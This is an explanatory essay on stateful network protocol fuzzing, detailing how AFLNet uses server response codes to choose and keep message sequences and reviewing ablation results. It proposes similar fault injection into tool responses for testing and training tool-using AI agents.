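# Stateful protocol fuzzing as a model for testing tool-using AI agents

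## What a protocol fuzzer and a tool-using agent have in common

Stateful protocol fuzzing is an automated way of testing network servers. A program called a fuzzer sends a server long sequences of messages, alters some of them and watches for crashes. It also uses the server's replies to estimate how far the exchange has progressed, and chooses the next message to alter based on that estimate. AI agents that use external tools also have long exchanges, and researchers have begun to test and train them by altering what the tools send back. These researchers often choose which reply to alter at random or by a fixed rule.

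### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically altered inputs and watching for failures. The name dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues fed streams of random characters to Unix programs. About 24% of the programs crashed, according to *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

Random characters rarely get far into a program that checks its input. Greybox fuzzers address this by taking lightweight measurements of each run. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which much later work builds on, adds a little code to the program before testing to record which branches each run executes. AFL starts with a few valid inputs, picks one, flips some bits or splices in a block of bytes, and runs the program on the result. It keeps the altered input only if that input reaches a branch no earlier input reached.

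A seed is an input that the fuzzer keeps to alter further, and the corpus is the collection of seeds. A seed's energy is the number of variants the fuzzer makes from it each time it picks that seed. AFL gives more energy to seeds that are short and run quickly. Progress accumulates in the corpus because an input that got past one check in the program becomes the starting point for getting past the next.

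### One FTP session

A server is a program that other programs reach over a network, and a client is a program that uses it. The client sends requests and the server sends responses. A protocol fixes the format of these messages and the order in which they may come. In the File Transfer Protocol (FTP), each response starts with a response code, a three-digit number that gives the client the outcome in short form. Meng, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *AFLNet Five Years Later*, print a recorded session between a client and LightFTP, a small FTP server:

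| Client's request | Response code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (client connects) | 220 | server ready |
| USER foo | 331 | user name accepted, password needed |
| PASS foo | 230 | logged in |
| MKD demo | 257 | directory created |
| CWD demo | 250 | action completed |
| STOR test.txt | 150, then 226 | file status fine, transfer complete |
| LIST | 150, then 226 | file status fine, transfer complete |
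| QUIT | 221 | goodbye |

The MKD command makes a directory on the server. It works here only because USER and PASS came first. If the client had sent the wrong password, PASS bar, LightFTP would have responded to both PASS and MKD with 530, "not logged in". The MKD message is byte-for-byte the same in both sessions, but the server's state is different. The state is where the server stands in its exchange with the client, given everything the client has sent so far. Jiang and colleagues define a state by the inputs that are valid in it, how the server processes them and the outputs it can give. A request may move the server from one state to another, and the states and the moves between them form a graph called a state machine.

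An outside observer can roughly track the session's state from the response codes. For example, the client is logged in after 230 but not after 530. However, different commands can produce the same codes. STOR uploads a file and LIST shows what is in a directory, but both produce 150 followed by 226.

### Why older fuzzers do badly on servers

AFL in its original form runs a program on one file and observes the result. It has no network connection and doesn't handle replies. A fuzzer that sends a server a single altered message per run tests only the initial state, so with LightFTP it never gets past the login. Fields in protocol messages also follow strict rules, and Jiang and colleagues point out that a server that finds, say, a wrong checksum will drop the message and close the connection. Most messages altered by blind bit-flipping therefore test only the server's ability to reject invalid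 input.

*AFLNET* (Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury) describes two ways developers tried to get around this, and the drawbacks of each. The first is to join all the requests of a session into a single file and have AFL alter that. AFL then treats every byte alike. If the interesting bug is in how LightFTP handles STOR, the fifth request, much of AFL's effort still goes into the four before it, and a variant that corrupts the password locks the client out of everything that follows. The second is to write a small test program that puts the server's code directly into one chosen state and fuzzes from there. This takes a lot of manual work and covers transitions between states poorly.

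To measure the handicap, AFLNet's developers gave AFL a network connection and compared it with AFLNet, which uses response codes to tell which state the server has reached. They ran each fuzzer 20 times, for 24 hours each time. On LightFTP, AFLNet covered 121% more code branches on average. On Live555, a video-streaming server, the gain was 3.5% and not statistically significant. The developers explain that valid sequences on Live555 are shorter and that most of the states missing from the recorded traffic are error states, which leaves less for a state-aware fuzzer to find. AFLNet also alters whole messages as well as bytes, which AFL does not, so the 121% gain can't be attributed to response codes alone.

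The other established approach starts from a model of the protocol. A tester describes the states, the permitted transitions and the format of each message, and a tool such as Peach or BooFuzz generates message sequences from that description. The tool can easily log in this way. But the model may not match the server, because it reflects one interpretation of a specification that may run to hundreds of pages. The server's programmers may have interpreted the specification differently, and they sometimes deliberately added to it.

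One example is in Live555, which implements a streaming protocol where a client first sends SETUP, to make the server ready, and then PLAY, to start the stream. In Live555, a SETUP message that includes a time range takes the server straight from its initial state to playing. According to a comment in the source code, this is not legal, but some clients do it anyway. The transition is harmless by itself, but a message of more than 20,000 bytes sent immediately afterward lets an attacker read up to eight bytes of memory that the server has already released. The flaw, CVE-2019-7314, received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. BooFuzz could not find it because a model that follows the standard does not include this transition. AFLNet found it in an hour and 38 minutes on average, and AFL with a network connection did not find it in 24 hours.

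Even if BooFuzz had reached the shortcut by luck, it would have gained little. Meng and colleagues note that fuzzers of this kind don't keep the sequences that led somewhere new or update their model while they run.

### The agent loop

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to functions it can invoke, such as a flight search or a database query. *How tool use works* describes the loop that Anthropic's Claude models follow. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The surrounding application runs the tool and sends back the output, called the tool response, with the whole conversation so far. The model reads the response and either makes another call or stops. An agent run is the full record of one attempt at a task, including its messages, tool calls and tool responses.

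*Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a paper on training data for agents, reproduces a short run of this kind. The user asks the agent to find a business-class fare from Crescent Hollow to Rivermist, set a $2,000 budget limit, book the flight, get the invoice and message customer support. The agent requests the fare using the city names, and the tool returns an error that no route exists between those airports. The agent looks up the nearest airport to each city and gets the codes CRH and RMS. It repeats the fare query with these codes and gets $560. It then books the flight, and the booking tool returns the number 3426812, which the agent passes to the invoice tool and then to the support tool.

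A competing model on the same task received the same error, offered to check nearby airports and never did. When the user asked for the invoice, it had no booking number, so it asked the user for one. The invoice call depends on the booking much as MKD depends on PASS. Sometimes the tools themselves enforce the sequence. In another task from *Trajectory2Gym*, an agent changed an item in a shop order before correcting the delivery address. The item change altered the order's status, so the shop's system rejected the new address.

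*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of customer-service tasks, formalizes this. The tools read and write a database whose contents make up a state *s*. A tool call *a* takes the database from *s* to a new state *s′* and produces a response *o*. The same *s* and *a* always produce the same *s′* and *o*. The agent sees only the responses, such as "Error: payment not found", and has to infer *s* from them. A protocol fuzzer that observes a server from outside similarly has to infer the server's state from response codes such as 257 and 530.

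### Corrupting a response

Corrupting a tool response means replacing it before the model reads it. Software on the connection between the agent and its tools can do this. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes one such program for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The program reads each tool call, determines whether to interfere, and in most cases forwards the call to the real tool and optionally changes the response. Neither the agent nor the tool needs to be modified. This practice is called fault injection, a term that also covers making a call fail outright.

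*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) separates faults by what the agent sees. A loud fault returns an explicit error, such as a timeout, a nonexistent tool or a wrong parameter name. A quiet fault returns a well-formed but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one entry missing. In this paper, quiet faults change only the returned value and leave the tool's real state as a successful call would have left it. Each run contains at most one fault, and later calls behave normally, so the agent has a fair chance to recover.

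The effect of a fault depends heavily on where it occurs, even in the short booking run. If the $560 fare is changed by up to 60 percent in either direction, it falls between $224 and $896, still well within the budget, so the agent may well book the same flight and quote the wrong price. If a digit of the booking number is changed, the flight is still booked, but the invoice call refers to a booking that may not exist, and the agent has to find out why. If one airport code is replaced with another valid one, the user could end up with a ticket to the wrong city. Corrupting the acknowledgement from customer support affects no later call, because it comes at the end of the run.

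Long runs make it impractical to corrupt each tool response in turn, as a tester could if there were only a few. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of office and professional work on a desktop computer, take an average of 318 tool calls with Claude Opus 4.7, compared with about 30 in the first version. Trying a dozen kinds of fault at every call, with one fault per run, would take about 3,800 runs for a single task.

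Each of those runs takes time and money. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks at a computer terminal. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed a median of 147 steps and 141 minutes on the tasks it solved. A tester who altered one response per run, covering all 147 steps, would need about two weeks of running time to test one kind of fault on one such task. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running one agent once through SWE-bench Verified, without injected faults, at several hundred dollars. That benchmark, a set of software-repair tasks, is one of the cheaper ones per task.

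*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a workbench for testing agents by injecting faults. The workbench records every tool response in a run, then runs the agent again with a response altered by one of 12 types of fault. Calls that match the recording get the recorded response, and once the agent departs from the recording, its calls go to the real tools. After applying a fix, a developer can repeat the identical fault to see whether the failure goes away.

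Researchers also inject faults to train agents. *PALADIN* (2025) builds training examples by injecting failures into recorded runs, cutting each run at the point of failure and having a stronger model write the recovery. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) logged 177,700 tool responses across nine benchmarks, of which 24,510 were errors, and injects the same kinds of failure into practice tasks. It keeps an altered task only if recovery is possible and checkable. Training needs recoverable faults, but testing does not, because a tester can also learn from a fault that wrecks the run. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that a small model trained with occasional random tool errors did about as well on error-free tasks as one trained without them, while frequent errors made learning slower and less stable.

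The last two projects both inject faults at random, with a set probability at each tool response or call. Kraishan instead injects the fault at the first suitable call once the run's step number reaches half the number of user messages in the task. None of these methods uses the earlier responses in the run to judge the agent's progress. AFLNet used response codes to make a similar choice among the messages of an FTP session. An agent run produces a comparable sequence of responses, such as a failed fare query, two successful lookups and a completed booking. Can that sequence be used to choose where to inject the next fault?

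## How AFLNet uses response codes to decide what to send next

AFLNet builds a graph of the response codes it has seen, counts what each part has yielded, and uses this to choose where to alter a session. It starts from ordinary recorded traffic and needs no description of the protocol's states. Meng and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop in which AFLNet picks a state, picks a saved message sequence that reaches it, alters what the client sends from there, runs the altered sequence against the server, and keeps it if the server does something new.

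### From recorded traffic to a graph of states

A tester first records a real client using the server, with a network recorder such as tcpdump. AFLNet then cuts the client's side of the recording into separate requests. This is easy in FTP, where each request begins with a command such as USER or PASS and ends with a carriage return and a line feed. Every other protocol needs its own rules for finding the end of a message and the code in a response. The developers needed only 200 lines of C to write these rules for the four protocols in their evaluation.

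AFLNet uses the list of requests as its first seed. It acts as the client and replays the requests, waiting for each response before sending the next one. It waits because many servers, including LightFTP, end the exchange if a request arrives too early. After the last request, AFLNet closes the connection and stops the server so that the next sequence starts from the same point.

From the responses AFLNet extracts the codes in order. The recorded LightFTP session gives this chain, where 0 stands for the server before its first response:

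0 → 220 → 331 → 230 → 257 → 250 → 150 → 226 → 150 → 226 → 221

AFLNet makes each distinct code a node in the inferred state machine. Each step from one code to the next becomes an arrow, labelled with the request and response. The upload and the directory listing share the nodes 150 and 226, and an arrow leads back from 226 to 150. The whole session produces nine nodes and nine arrows. AFLNet also stores, with each request, the codes seen up to and including the server's response to it. For USER foo these are 220 and 331, and for PASS foo they are 220, 331 and 230. AFLNet later uses these lists to decide where to cut a sequence.

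A tester can supply a partial graph at the start, but AFLNet can also begin with an empty one. It adds to the graph whenever a sequence triggers a transition that the graph doesn't yet contain.

### Choosing a state

AFLNet keeps three counts for each state: how many altered sequences have passed through it, how many times AFLNet has selected it as the target, and how many coverage-increasing sequences AFLNet has saved while targeting it. Each saved sequence counts toward the state that was the target at the time, wherever in the session the new behaviour appeared.

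The default rule for turning these counts into a choice has the name FAVOR. Liu, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact on The Performance of Stateful Network Protocol Fuzzing*, describe it only as "an intuitive formula". Généreux (2025), in *Syntax-Aware Greybox Protocol Fuzzing*, prints it in the notation of the C programming language. In ordinary notation it is:

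score = ⌈1000 × 2^(−log₁₀(selected × log₁₀(exercised + 1) + 1)) × 2^(ln(discoveries + 1))⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up, and ln is the natural logarithm. AFLNet selects each state with a probability equal to its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The formula looks less forbidding with the powers of two rearranged:

score ≈ 1000 × (discoveries + 1)^0.69 ÷ (selected × log₁₀(exercised + 1) + 1)^0.30

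Here is how it would treat three LightFTP states, with made-up counts and no other states in the graph:

| State | Exercised | Selected | Discoveries | Score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 331, password needed | 99,999 | 20 | 0 | 250 | 11% |
| 230, logged in | 99,999 | 20 | 9 | 1,230 | 54% |
| 257, directory created | 999 | 3 | 1 | 809 | 35% |

State 257 has led to only one discovery, but AFLNet still selects it about a third of the time because it has hardly been tried. The number of past discoveries has the largest exponent in a state's score. Ten times as many selections roughly halve the score, while nine discoveries multiply it by almost five.

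The number of sequences that have passed through a state matters much less, because the formula first takes its logarithm. Increasing that number from a thousand to a million lowers the score by about a fifth at most. Meng and colleagues describe the chance of selection as inversely proportional to the share of altered sequences that have passed through the state, which suggests a much stronger effect than the formula has.

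FAVOR also counts total discoveries rather than discoveries per attempt. If a state keeps yielding discoveries at a steady rate, doubling both its selections and its discoveries raises its score by about 30%, so AFLNet spends more and more of its effort on that state. Liu and colleagues object that the rule has no principled way to balance states that have yielded discoveries against states AFLNet has barely explored. They replaced it with a formula from game-playing search programs. The new formula adds a state's discoveries per selection to a bonus for states the fuzzer has rarely tried.

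This is a standard problem in machine learning, often pictured as a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. *The Bandit's States*, by Borcherding, Giraud and colleagues, presents four fuzzers that choose states with well-known algorithms for this problem. In preliminary tests on one server for industrial control systems, all four covered significantly less code than AFLNet. That is weak evidence for AFLNet's formula because AFLNet began with a complete recorded exchange, while the others had information only about individual states. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, FAVOR covered about as much code as choosing states at random or taking them in turn.

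AFLNet can't use the scores at first because the counts start empty. Liu, Shen and Zhou (2024) report in *Stateful protocol fuzzing with statemap-based reverse state selection* that it first goes through the states in turn for five rounds. Généreux says this warm-up lasts five selections in total, while Pham and colleagues describe an initial period of random choice. The papers treat FAVOR as the default rule, but Généreux notes that AFLNet goes through the states in turn if the user doesn't specify a rule.

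AFLNet also uses state selection only part of the time. In the version that Meng and colleagues describe, it begins with AFL's ordinary method, taking the next sequence from the queue and altering a randomly chosen stretch of it. If a set time passes without a crash or a new sequence worth keeping, it switches to the state scores, and it returns to the queue once it finds either. Throughout the run, response codes help decide which sequences to keep, but they decide where to alter a sequence only when AFL's method has stalled.

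### Prefix, middle and suffix

Suppose AFLNet selects state 331, where LightFTP has accepted a user name and is waiting for the password. It looks only at the seeds that reach 331, and among these it prefers sequences that are short, run quickly and visit many states. Early in the test there is just one, the recorded session. AFLNet cuts it into three parts:

| Part | Requests | What AFLNet does |
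|---|---|---|
| Prefix | USER foo | sends it unchanged, to bring the server to 331 |
| Middle | PASS foo | alters it |
| Suffix | MKD demo, CWD demo, STOR test.txt, LIST, QUIT | sends it unchanged |

AFLNet splits a sequence *M* into three parts, *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃, and mutates only the second, which gives the new sequence *M*′ = ⟨*M*₁, mutate(*M*₂), *M*₃⟩. *M*₁ ends with the request that first produces the chosen state. Meng and colleagues define *M*₂ as the longest run of further requests during which the server remains in that state.

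The developers' own account of the example puts PASS foo in the middle, although this definition, taken literally, would leave nothing to alter, because PASS foo moves the server out of 331. According to Généreux's description of the code, the middle starts with the first request sent once the server is in the chosen state. It ends as soon as the server sends its next response code, even if the code is unchanged. In his example, a client creates two directories in a row, and the server responds with 257 both times. If 257 is selected, the first MKD command belongs to the prefix and the second is the entire middle. The middle is therefore usually a single request, so selecting a state mostly means selecting one message to alter.

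AFLNet sends the suffix after the middle, even though stopping there would save time, because its developers noticed in early experiments that the effect of an altered request may appear only in later responses. For instance, if AFLNet changes the directory name in CWD, the server might accept the command and then behave differently when the client uploads a file.

Some suffixes are not worth sending. Liu, Shen and Zhou point out that once a request makes the server end the connection, nothing sent earlier can affect what follows, so their fuzzer cuts sequences at such points. They also found that some of the seeds AFLNet had saved after 24 hours contained hundreds of messages, many of them repeats. AFLNet leaves out AFL's step for trimming useless parts from seeds.

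### Altering the middle

AFLNet can alter the middle of a message sequence by changing bytes or whole messages. Most of the byte-level operations come from AFL. They flip a bit, add or subtract a small number, insert or delete blocks of bytes, or overwrite a field with a value that often causes trouble, such as one just past the largest a field can hold. A tester can also supply a dictionary of protocol keywords to insert.

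AFLNet adds its own message-level operations, which replace the middle of the sequence with a different message, add one before or after it, or duplicate it. The replacement and added messages come from a pool that AFLNet fills from the recorded traffic and its own earlier variants. Meng and colleagues also list deletion of whole messages. Généreux counts 21 operations, only four of which act on whole messages.

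AFLNet creates each new variant by applying between 1 and 128 randomly chosen operations in sequence, so a change as neat as PASS foo to PASS bar is unusual. Dozens of changes to an eight-character line usually produce something that isn't an FTP command, and Généreux suspects that the server rejects most variants at its first format check.

When AFLNet has used up the energy it assigned to a sequence, it tries splicing. It compares the middle of the sequence with another seed and finds the first and last bytes where they differ. It then picks a point between those bytes and joins the front of one to the tail of the other. In an example from Généreux, USER ubuntu joined to a seed containing ABORT and QUIT becomes "USER ubuBORT" followed by QUIT. AFLNet makes another batch of variants from the spliced version, and repeats this process 15 times by default before it picks a new state.

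Repeated insertion and duplication can make the middle very long. AFLNet limits it to one message more than the longest initial recording and puts anything left over into the last message. For the LightFTP session, which has seven requests, the limit is eight. The limit applies only to the middle, so a saved sequence can still grow when AFLNet selects it again. This would explain the seeds with hundreds of messages.

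### Deciding what to keep

If a variant crashes the server, AFLNet saves it in a separate collection. It keeps any other variant as a seed if the responses show a new state or transition, or if the variant runs a branch of the server's code that no earlier sequence ran. It discards the rest.

Both tests use the same table of counters, called the bitmap. AFL already had this table, 64 KB in size, for recording branches. Each time the program moves from one block of code to another, AFL adds one to a counter whose position depends on the identifying numbers of both blocks:

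index = cur_loc XOR (prev_loc >> 1)

XOR combines the two numbers bit by bit. The symbol >> shifts the earlier one by a single bit, so that going from block A to block B uses a different counter than going from B to A. AFLNet's developers noticed that many of the counters usually remain empty. They set aside the first SHIFT_SIZE counters for state transitions and moved the branches into the remainder:

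branch index = (cur_loc XOR (prev_loc >> 1)) mod (MAP_SIZE − SHIFT_SIZE) + SHIFT_SIZE

transition index = (prev_state × STATE_SIZE + cur_state) mod SHIFT_SIZE

MAP_SIZE is the total number of counters, and mod gives the remainder after division. AFLNet numbers the states from 1, and STATE_SIZE is the largest number of states the tester expects. Meng and colleagues set STATE_SIZE to 256 and used half the bitmap for transitions, which is 32,768 counters in a 64 KB bitmap.

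Now the altered login can go through the test. AFLNet sends the wrong password, PASS bar, gets 530 and carries on with the suffix. LightFTP responds with 530 to every command that requires a login, and then to QUIT with 221:

0 → 220 → 331 → 530 → 530 → 530 → 530 → 530 → 221

Suppose the codes in the original session have the numbers 1 to 8 in order of appearance, starting with 220, so that 331 is number 2, 230 is number 3 and 221 is number 8. The new code, 530, becomes number 9. The normal login from 331 to 230 has the index 2 × 256 + 3 = 515, and AFLNet filled that counter during the first replay. The altered session fills three counters that were empty:

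| Transition | Cause | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 331 → 530 | PASS bar | 2 × 256 + 9 = 521 |
| 530 → 530 | MKD, CWD, STOR, LIST | 9 × 256 + 9 = 2313 |
| 530 → 221 | QUIT | 9 × 256 + 8 = 2312 |

AFLNet keeps the sequence, adds state 530 and the three transitions to the graph, and records a discovery for state 331. Two of the transitions came from the suffix, so AFLNet would have missed them if it had stopped after the wrong password.

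A new code isn't necessarily useful. Most commands sent from state 530 lead back to 530, and the test for new transitions doesn't distinguish such a state from the start of a rich new part of the protocol. The selection formula gradually corrects for this by lowering the state's score. Its score is 1,000 until AFLNet first selects it, and 356 after ten selections without a discovery, if 999 sequences have passed through it by then.

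AFLNet also keeps a sequence that raises the count on a known transition, so it can keep one just for going around the 530 loop more often than before. However, with the settings above, two states whose numbers differ by 128 share the counters for their outgoing transitions. On a server with more than 128 states, AFLNet can overlook a new transition because a different one has already used the same counter.

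### The shortcut in Live555

AFLNet's discovery of CVE-2019-7314 in the Live555 streaming server shows the value of keeping intermediate sequences. The SETUP request that takes the server straight from its initial state to playing is harmless unless an oversized message follows it, so a fuzzer that saved only crashing sequences would discard it. According to Pham and colleagues, AFLNet generated a sequence with this transition by chance, saved it, and kept altering it until it found the flaw.

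It is less clear that AFLNet found the flaw because of response codes. The state names INIT, READY and PLAY come from the developers' later analysis of the flaw. The streaming protocol uses the same code, 200, for a successful SETUP and a successful PLAY, so the shortcut may not have appeared in AFLNet's graph as a new transition. AFLNet could also have kept the sequence because it ran new parts of the server's code. Pham and colleagues don't report whether the sequence produced a new transition, ran new code, or did both.

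The comparison with AFL suggests some advantage, since AFL with a network connection also keeps inputs that run new code but missed this flaw. However, it found the other three Live555 flaws that AFLNet found, one of them only about three minutes later than AFLNet on average. AFLNet's message-level alterations might also explain the difference, as with the coverage gain on LightFTP.

### What AFLNet assumes about the server

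AFLNet relies on the server making the same state transitions each time it receives the same sequence of requests. Otherwise, a prefix that led to 331 in one run might lead to a different state in the next. AFLNet would then alter a message in the wrong state and record the outcome under the wrong node.

Repeatable behaviour depends on a clean reset. Stopping the server clears what it holds in memory but not what it has written to disk. If the directory created by `MKD demo` were still there at the next replay, the same command would fail. AFLNet therefore also runs a clean-up script after each sequence, which is one reason it runs only about 20 sequences per second.

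The third assumption is that each state is uniquely identifiable, but response codes often don't identify states uniquely. For protocols that have no such codes, Meng and colleagues suggest adding a line to the server's source code, if it is available, to print the current state. In other protocols, one code covers several situations. Liu and colleagues give the example of NLST, an FTP command that lists the files matching a pattern. In one session, the client logs in and sends NLST while the directory is empty. In another, it first creates a directory and uploads a file, then sends the same NLST command. Altering the pattern is much more useful in the second session, because the server has names to compare it with.

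The server in this example responds with 250 to both a successful NLST and a successful upload. AFLNet therefore has one node, with one set of counts, for both "just listed an empty directory" and "just uploaded a file". When it selects 250, it may well take a sequence in which no file exists. Each fruitless attempt lowers the score of the whole node, even though the situation with an uploaded file was worth exploring. Liu and colleagues separated the two situations by identifying a state by all the codes received so far in the session instead of only the latest one.

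## Controlled experiments on response codes as a state signal

An ablation switches off one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can isolate the effect of response codes, which comparing AFLNet with AFL can't. Meng and colleagues ablated AFLNet on 12 servers from ProFuzzBench, a public benchmark for protocol fuzzers. They ran each variant 10 times on each server, for 24 hours each time, and counted the code branches and state transitions it reached.

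On LightFTP, an AFLNet variant that ignored response codes covered 356 branches on average. A variant that also kept sequences that showed new transitions covered 347, as did the full AFLNet, which also uses the codes to choose where to alter a session. Response codes therefore appear to explain none of AFLNet's 121% lead over AFL on this server. The lead probably comes from treating the session as a series of messages, which lets AFLNet alter one message and leave the login intact.

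### Response codes as the only feedback

A tester can't measure code coverage on a server that runs on someone else's machine. To see how well response codes work by themselves, Meng and colleagues compared a variant with state feedback but no code-coverage feedback to a variant with neither.

State feedback alone led to significantly higher code coverage on six of the 12 servers. Bftpd, LightFTP, ProFTPD and Pure-FTPd are FTP servers, DNSmasq looks up internet domain names, and Kamailio sets up internet phone calls. On Bftpd, the variant with only response codes did about as well as the full AFLNet. The codes hardly changed the final coverage on OpenSSH (secure remote login) and TinyDTLS (encrypted connections), but the fuzzer reached it about six times faster on OpenSSH and four times faster on TinyDTLS. They made almost no difference on the remaining four servers, which were DCMTK (medical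 images), Exim (email), forked-daapd (music streaming) and Live555.

Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of states each server reveals, though they measure state coverage by counting transitions. DCMTK showed three transitions and Bftpd 334. Across the benchmark, the six servers with clear gains all showed at least 300 transitions, and the four with no gain all showed fewer than 90. OpenSSH is the exception, with about 30,500 transitions but only a gain in speed.

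Response codes alone gave a clear gain on six of the 12 servers, but those six include all four FTP servers in the benchmark, and FTP's response codes are unusually informative. Counted by protocol, response codes alone gave a clear gain in only three of nine.

### Response codes on top of code coverage

A tester who has the server's source code can measure code coverage directly, so response codes are useful to that tester only if they improve on coverage feedback alone. Meng and colleagues compared a fuzzer variant that used only code coverage feedback with one that added state feedback. Both selected sequences in the order of AFL's queue, so they differed only in whether they kept a sequence for reaching a new state or transition. Adding state feedback changed average branch coverage by 0.01%.

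An average can hide a real effect if runs vary a lot, so the paper also reports the Vargha-Delaney effect size (Â₁₂). Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen run with state feedback beats a randomly chosen run without it, counting a tie as half a win. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and 1 means every run with state feedback beat every run without it. Meng and colleagues treat 0.71 or more as a substantial advantage and 0.29 or less as a substantial disadvantage.

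The table below combines their results and sorts the servers by the number of transitions observed with both kinds of feedback. The last column shows the result of the earlier comparison between response codes alone and no feedback.

| Server | Transitions, code feedback only | Transitions, both | Change in branch coverage | Â₁₂ for branch coverage | Codes alone against no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
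| DCMTK | 3 | 3 | +0.32% | 0.56 | no difference |
| TinyDTLS | 31 | 38 | +0.23% | 0.50 | faster |
| forked-daapd | 22 | 38 | +0.69% | 0.54 | no difference |
| Exim | 62 | 76 | +0.53% | 0.46 | no difference |
| Live555 | 75 | 88 | +0.31% | 0.53 | no difference |
| Kamailio | 89 | 300 | −0.49% | 0.43 | more code |
| Bftpd | 171 | 334 | +1.38% | 0.72 | more code |
| LightFTP | 179 | 389 | −2.42% | 0.21 | more code |
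| Pure-FTPd | 292 | 420 | +0.72% | 0.45 | more code |
| ProFTPD | 251 | 474 | +0.25% | 0.55 | more code |
| DNSmasq | 283 | 27,364 | −0.28% | 0.43 | more code |
| OpenSSH | 94 | 30,481 | −1.10% | 0.20 | faster |

Only Bftpd shows a substantial gain in code coverage, while LightFTP and OpenSSH show substantial losses. The paper's text gives LightFTP as the one significant improvement, but its table shows a loss. The gain on Bftpd is doubtful because, unlike the two losses, it isn't significant at the usual 5% level. With ten runs on each side, the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of runs, reaches that level only if Â₁₂ is at least 0.77 or at most 0.23. On Exim and Pure-FTPd the average rose slightly, but a run without state feedback was slightly more likely to cover more code than a run with it.

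Fuzzers find more transitions with state feedback. On every server except DCMTK, every run with it recorded more transitions than every run without it. The paper reports an average increase of 35.67 times the original number, but two servers account for almost all of that. The number of transitions grew by 325 times on OpenSSH and by about 96 times on DNSmasq. On the other ten servers it grew by 72% on average, and the median increase across all 12 was 80%.

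The state signal fails in different ways on DCMTK and OpenSSH. On DCMTK, AFLNet records the same three transitions with or without state feedback. No altered message sequence produces a new transition, so the feedback never identifies a sequence worth keeping.

OpenSSH has the opposite problem. Its 30,481 transitions require at least 175 different codes, because a graph with *n* nodes has at most *n*² arrows. Meng and colleagues don't explain where so many codes come from. Encryption may be the cause, since SSH encrypts most of a session and a number read from an encrypted reply would be arbitrary. Each new transition is a reason to keep a sequence, so tens of thousands of them can fill the queue with sequences that run no new code. The full AFLNet recorded about 35,400 transitions on OpenSSH, more than the 32,768 counters it reserves for them, so some had to share a counter.

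The number of labels doesn't fully explain these results, though. DNSmasq has nearly as many transitions as OpenSSH, yet its codes were clearly better than no feedback. LightFTP and Bftpd implement the same protocol and have similar numbers of transitions, but state feedback lowered coverage on one and may have raised it on the other. Meng and colleagues found no correlation between the number of states observed and the change in code coverage. A useful signal may require a moderate number of labels, but these results give no reason to think that is enough when code coverage is already available.

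### Choosing where to alter a session

AFLNet also uses response codes to choose which state to target. A third experiment compared three variants that had both kinds of feedback and differed only in how they chose sequences. One followed AFL's queue, another always used the state scores, and standard AFLNet switched between the two.

Always using the state scores covered about 2% less code on average than following the queue, mainly because of a 16% loss on Pure-FTPd. It found fewer transitions than the queue on six servers and more on five. Switching between the two methods covered 1.65% more code than using the state scores alone, but 0.52% less than the queue alone. Switching was substantially better than the queue on four servers and worse by the same standard on another four, according to the paper's threshold for Â₁₂.

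A strategy that finds more states can even cover less code. On Pure-FTPd, switching found 24% more transitions than the queue but covered 8.6% less code, and every run that followed the queue covered more code than every run that switched. Meng and colleagues suggest following the queue to maximize code coverage and switching to reach more states.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a bad scoring formula could explain these results. They ran three rules for selecting states (FAVOR, random choice and taking the states in turn) five times each, for 24 hours, on six servers. Average coverage under the three rules differed by less than 1.2% on each server, and the differences were not statistically significant.

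They then combined their two changes, the game-playing formula and states identified by the whole sequence of codes, in a fuzzer called AFLNetLegion. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, arranges these states in a tree and, starting from the root, repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest score:

score = *D*/*S* + ρ √(2 ln *P* / *S*)

*S* is the number of times the fuzzer has selected the node, *P* is the number of times it has selected the node's parent, and *D* is the number of new response-code sequences it has found by selecting the node. The second term is the bonus for rarely tried nodes, and the constant ρ sets its weight. A node that has never been selected has an infinite score, so the fuzzer selects it first.

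Liu and colleagues tested this on the ProFTPD code that matches file names against patterns, which their NLST example also exercises. They picked ten hard-to-reach blocks of that code and ran AFLNet and AFLNetLegion 50 times each, for 12 hours per run. AFLNetLegion was at least twice as likely as AFLNet to reach each block. For example, it reached the code for matching a file name preceded by a path in ten runs, while AFLNet reached it in one. AFLNetLegion also sent more than 15 times as many NLST requests. This shows that finer states can direct a fuzzer to the right command, although the researchers chose the blocks because the blocks suited the method.

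The advantage disappeared on whole servers. AFLNetLegion's coverage did not differ significantly from that of the best AFLNet rule on five of the six servers, and it was 22% lower on OpenSSH.

The formula helps to explain the failure on OpenSSH. If the fuzzer has selected a node 100 times and its parent 1,000 times, and ρ is 1, the second term is 0.37. If half of the node's selections led to a discovery, the first term is 0.5, so the node's record matters more than how rarely the fuzzer has tried it. If only one in a hundred did, the first term is 0.01, and the fuzzer mostly spreads its attempts around. On ProFTPD, about 50% of the responses AFLNetLegion received were new sequences, compared with less than 1.2% on OpenSSH. FAVOR also found 89% of its new sequences on OpenSSH by selecting the first state, where there is no prefix to preserve, so a method for choosing the best prefix can help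 little there.

Liu and colleagues also blame AFLNet's low speed, because a fuzzer that picks a promising state may not have time to generate enough variants to benefit from it. Borcherding and colleagues tried bandit algorithms, but according to Meng and colleagues, these kept the fuzzer from reaching deeper states.

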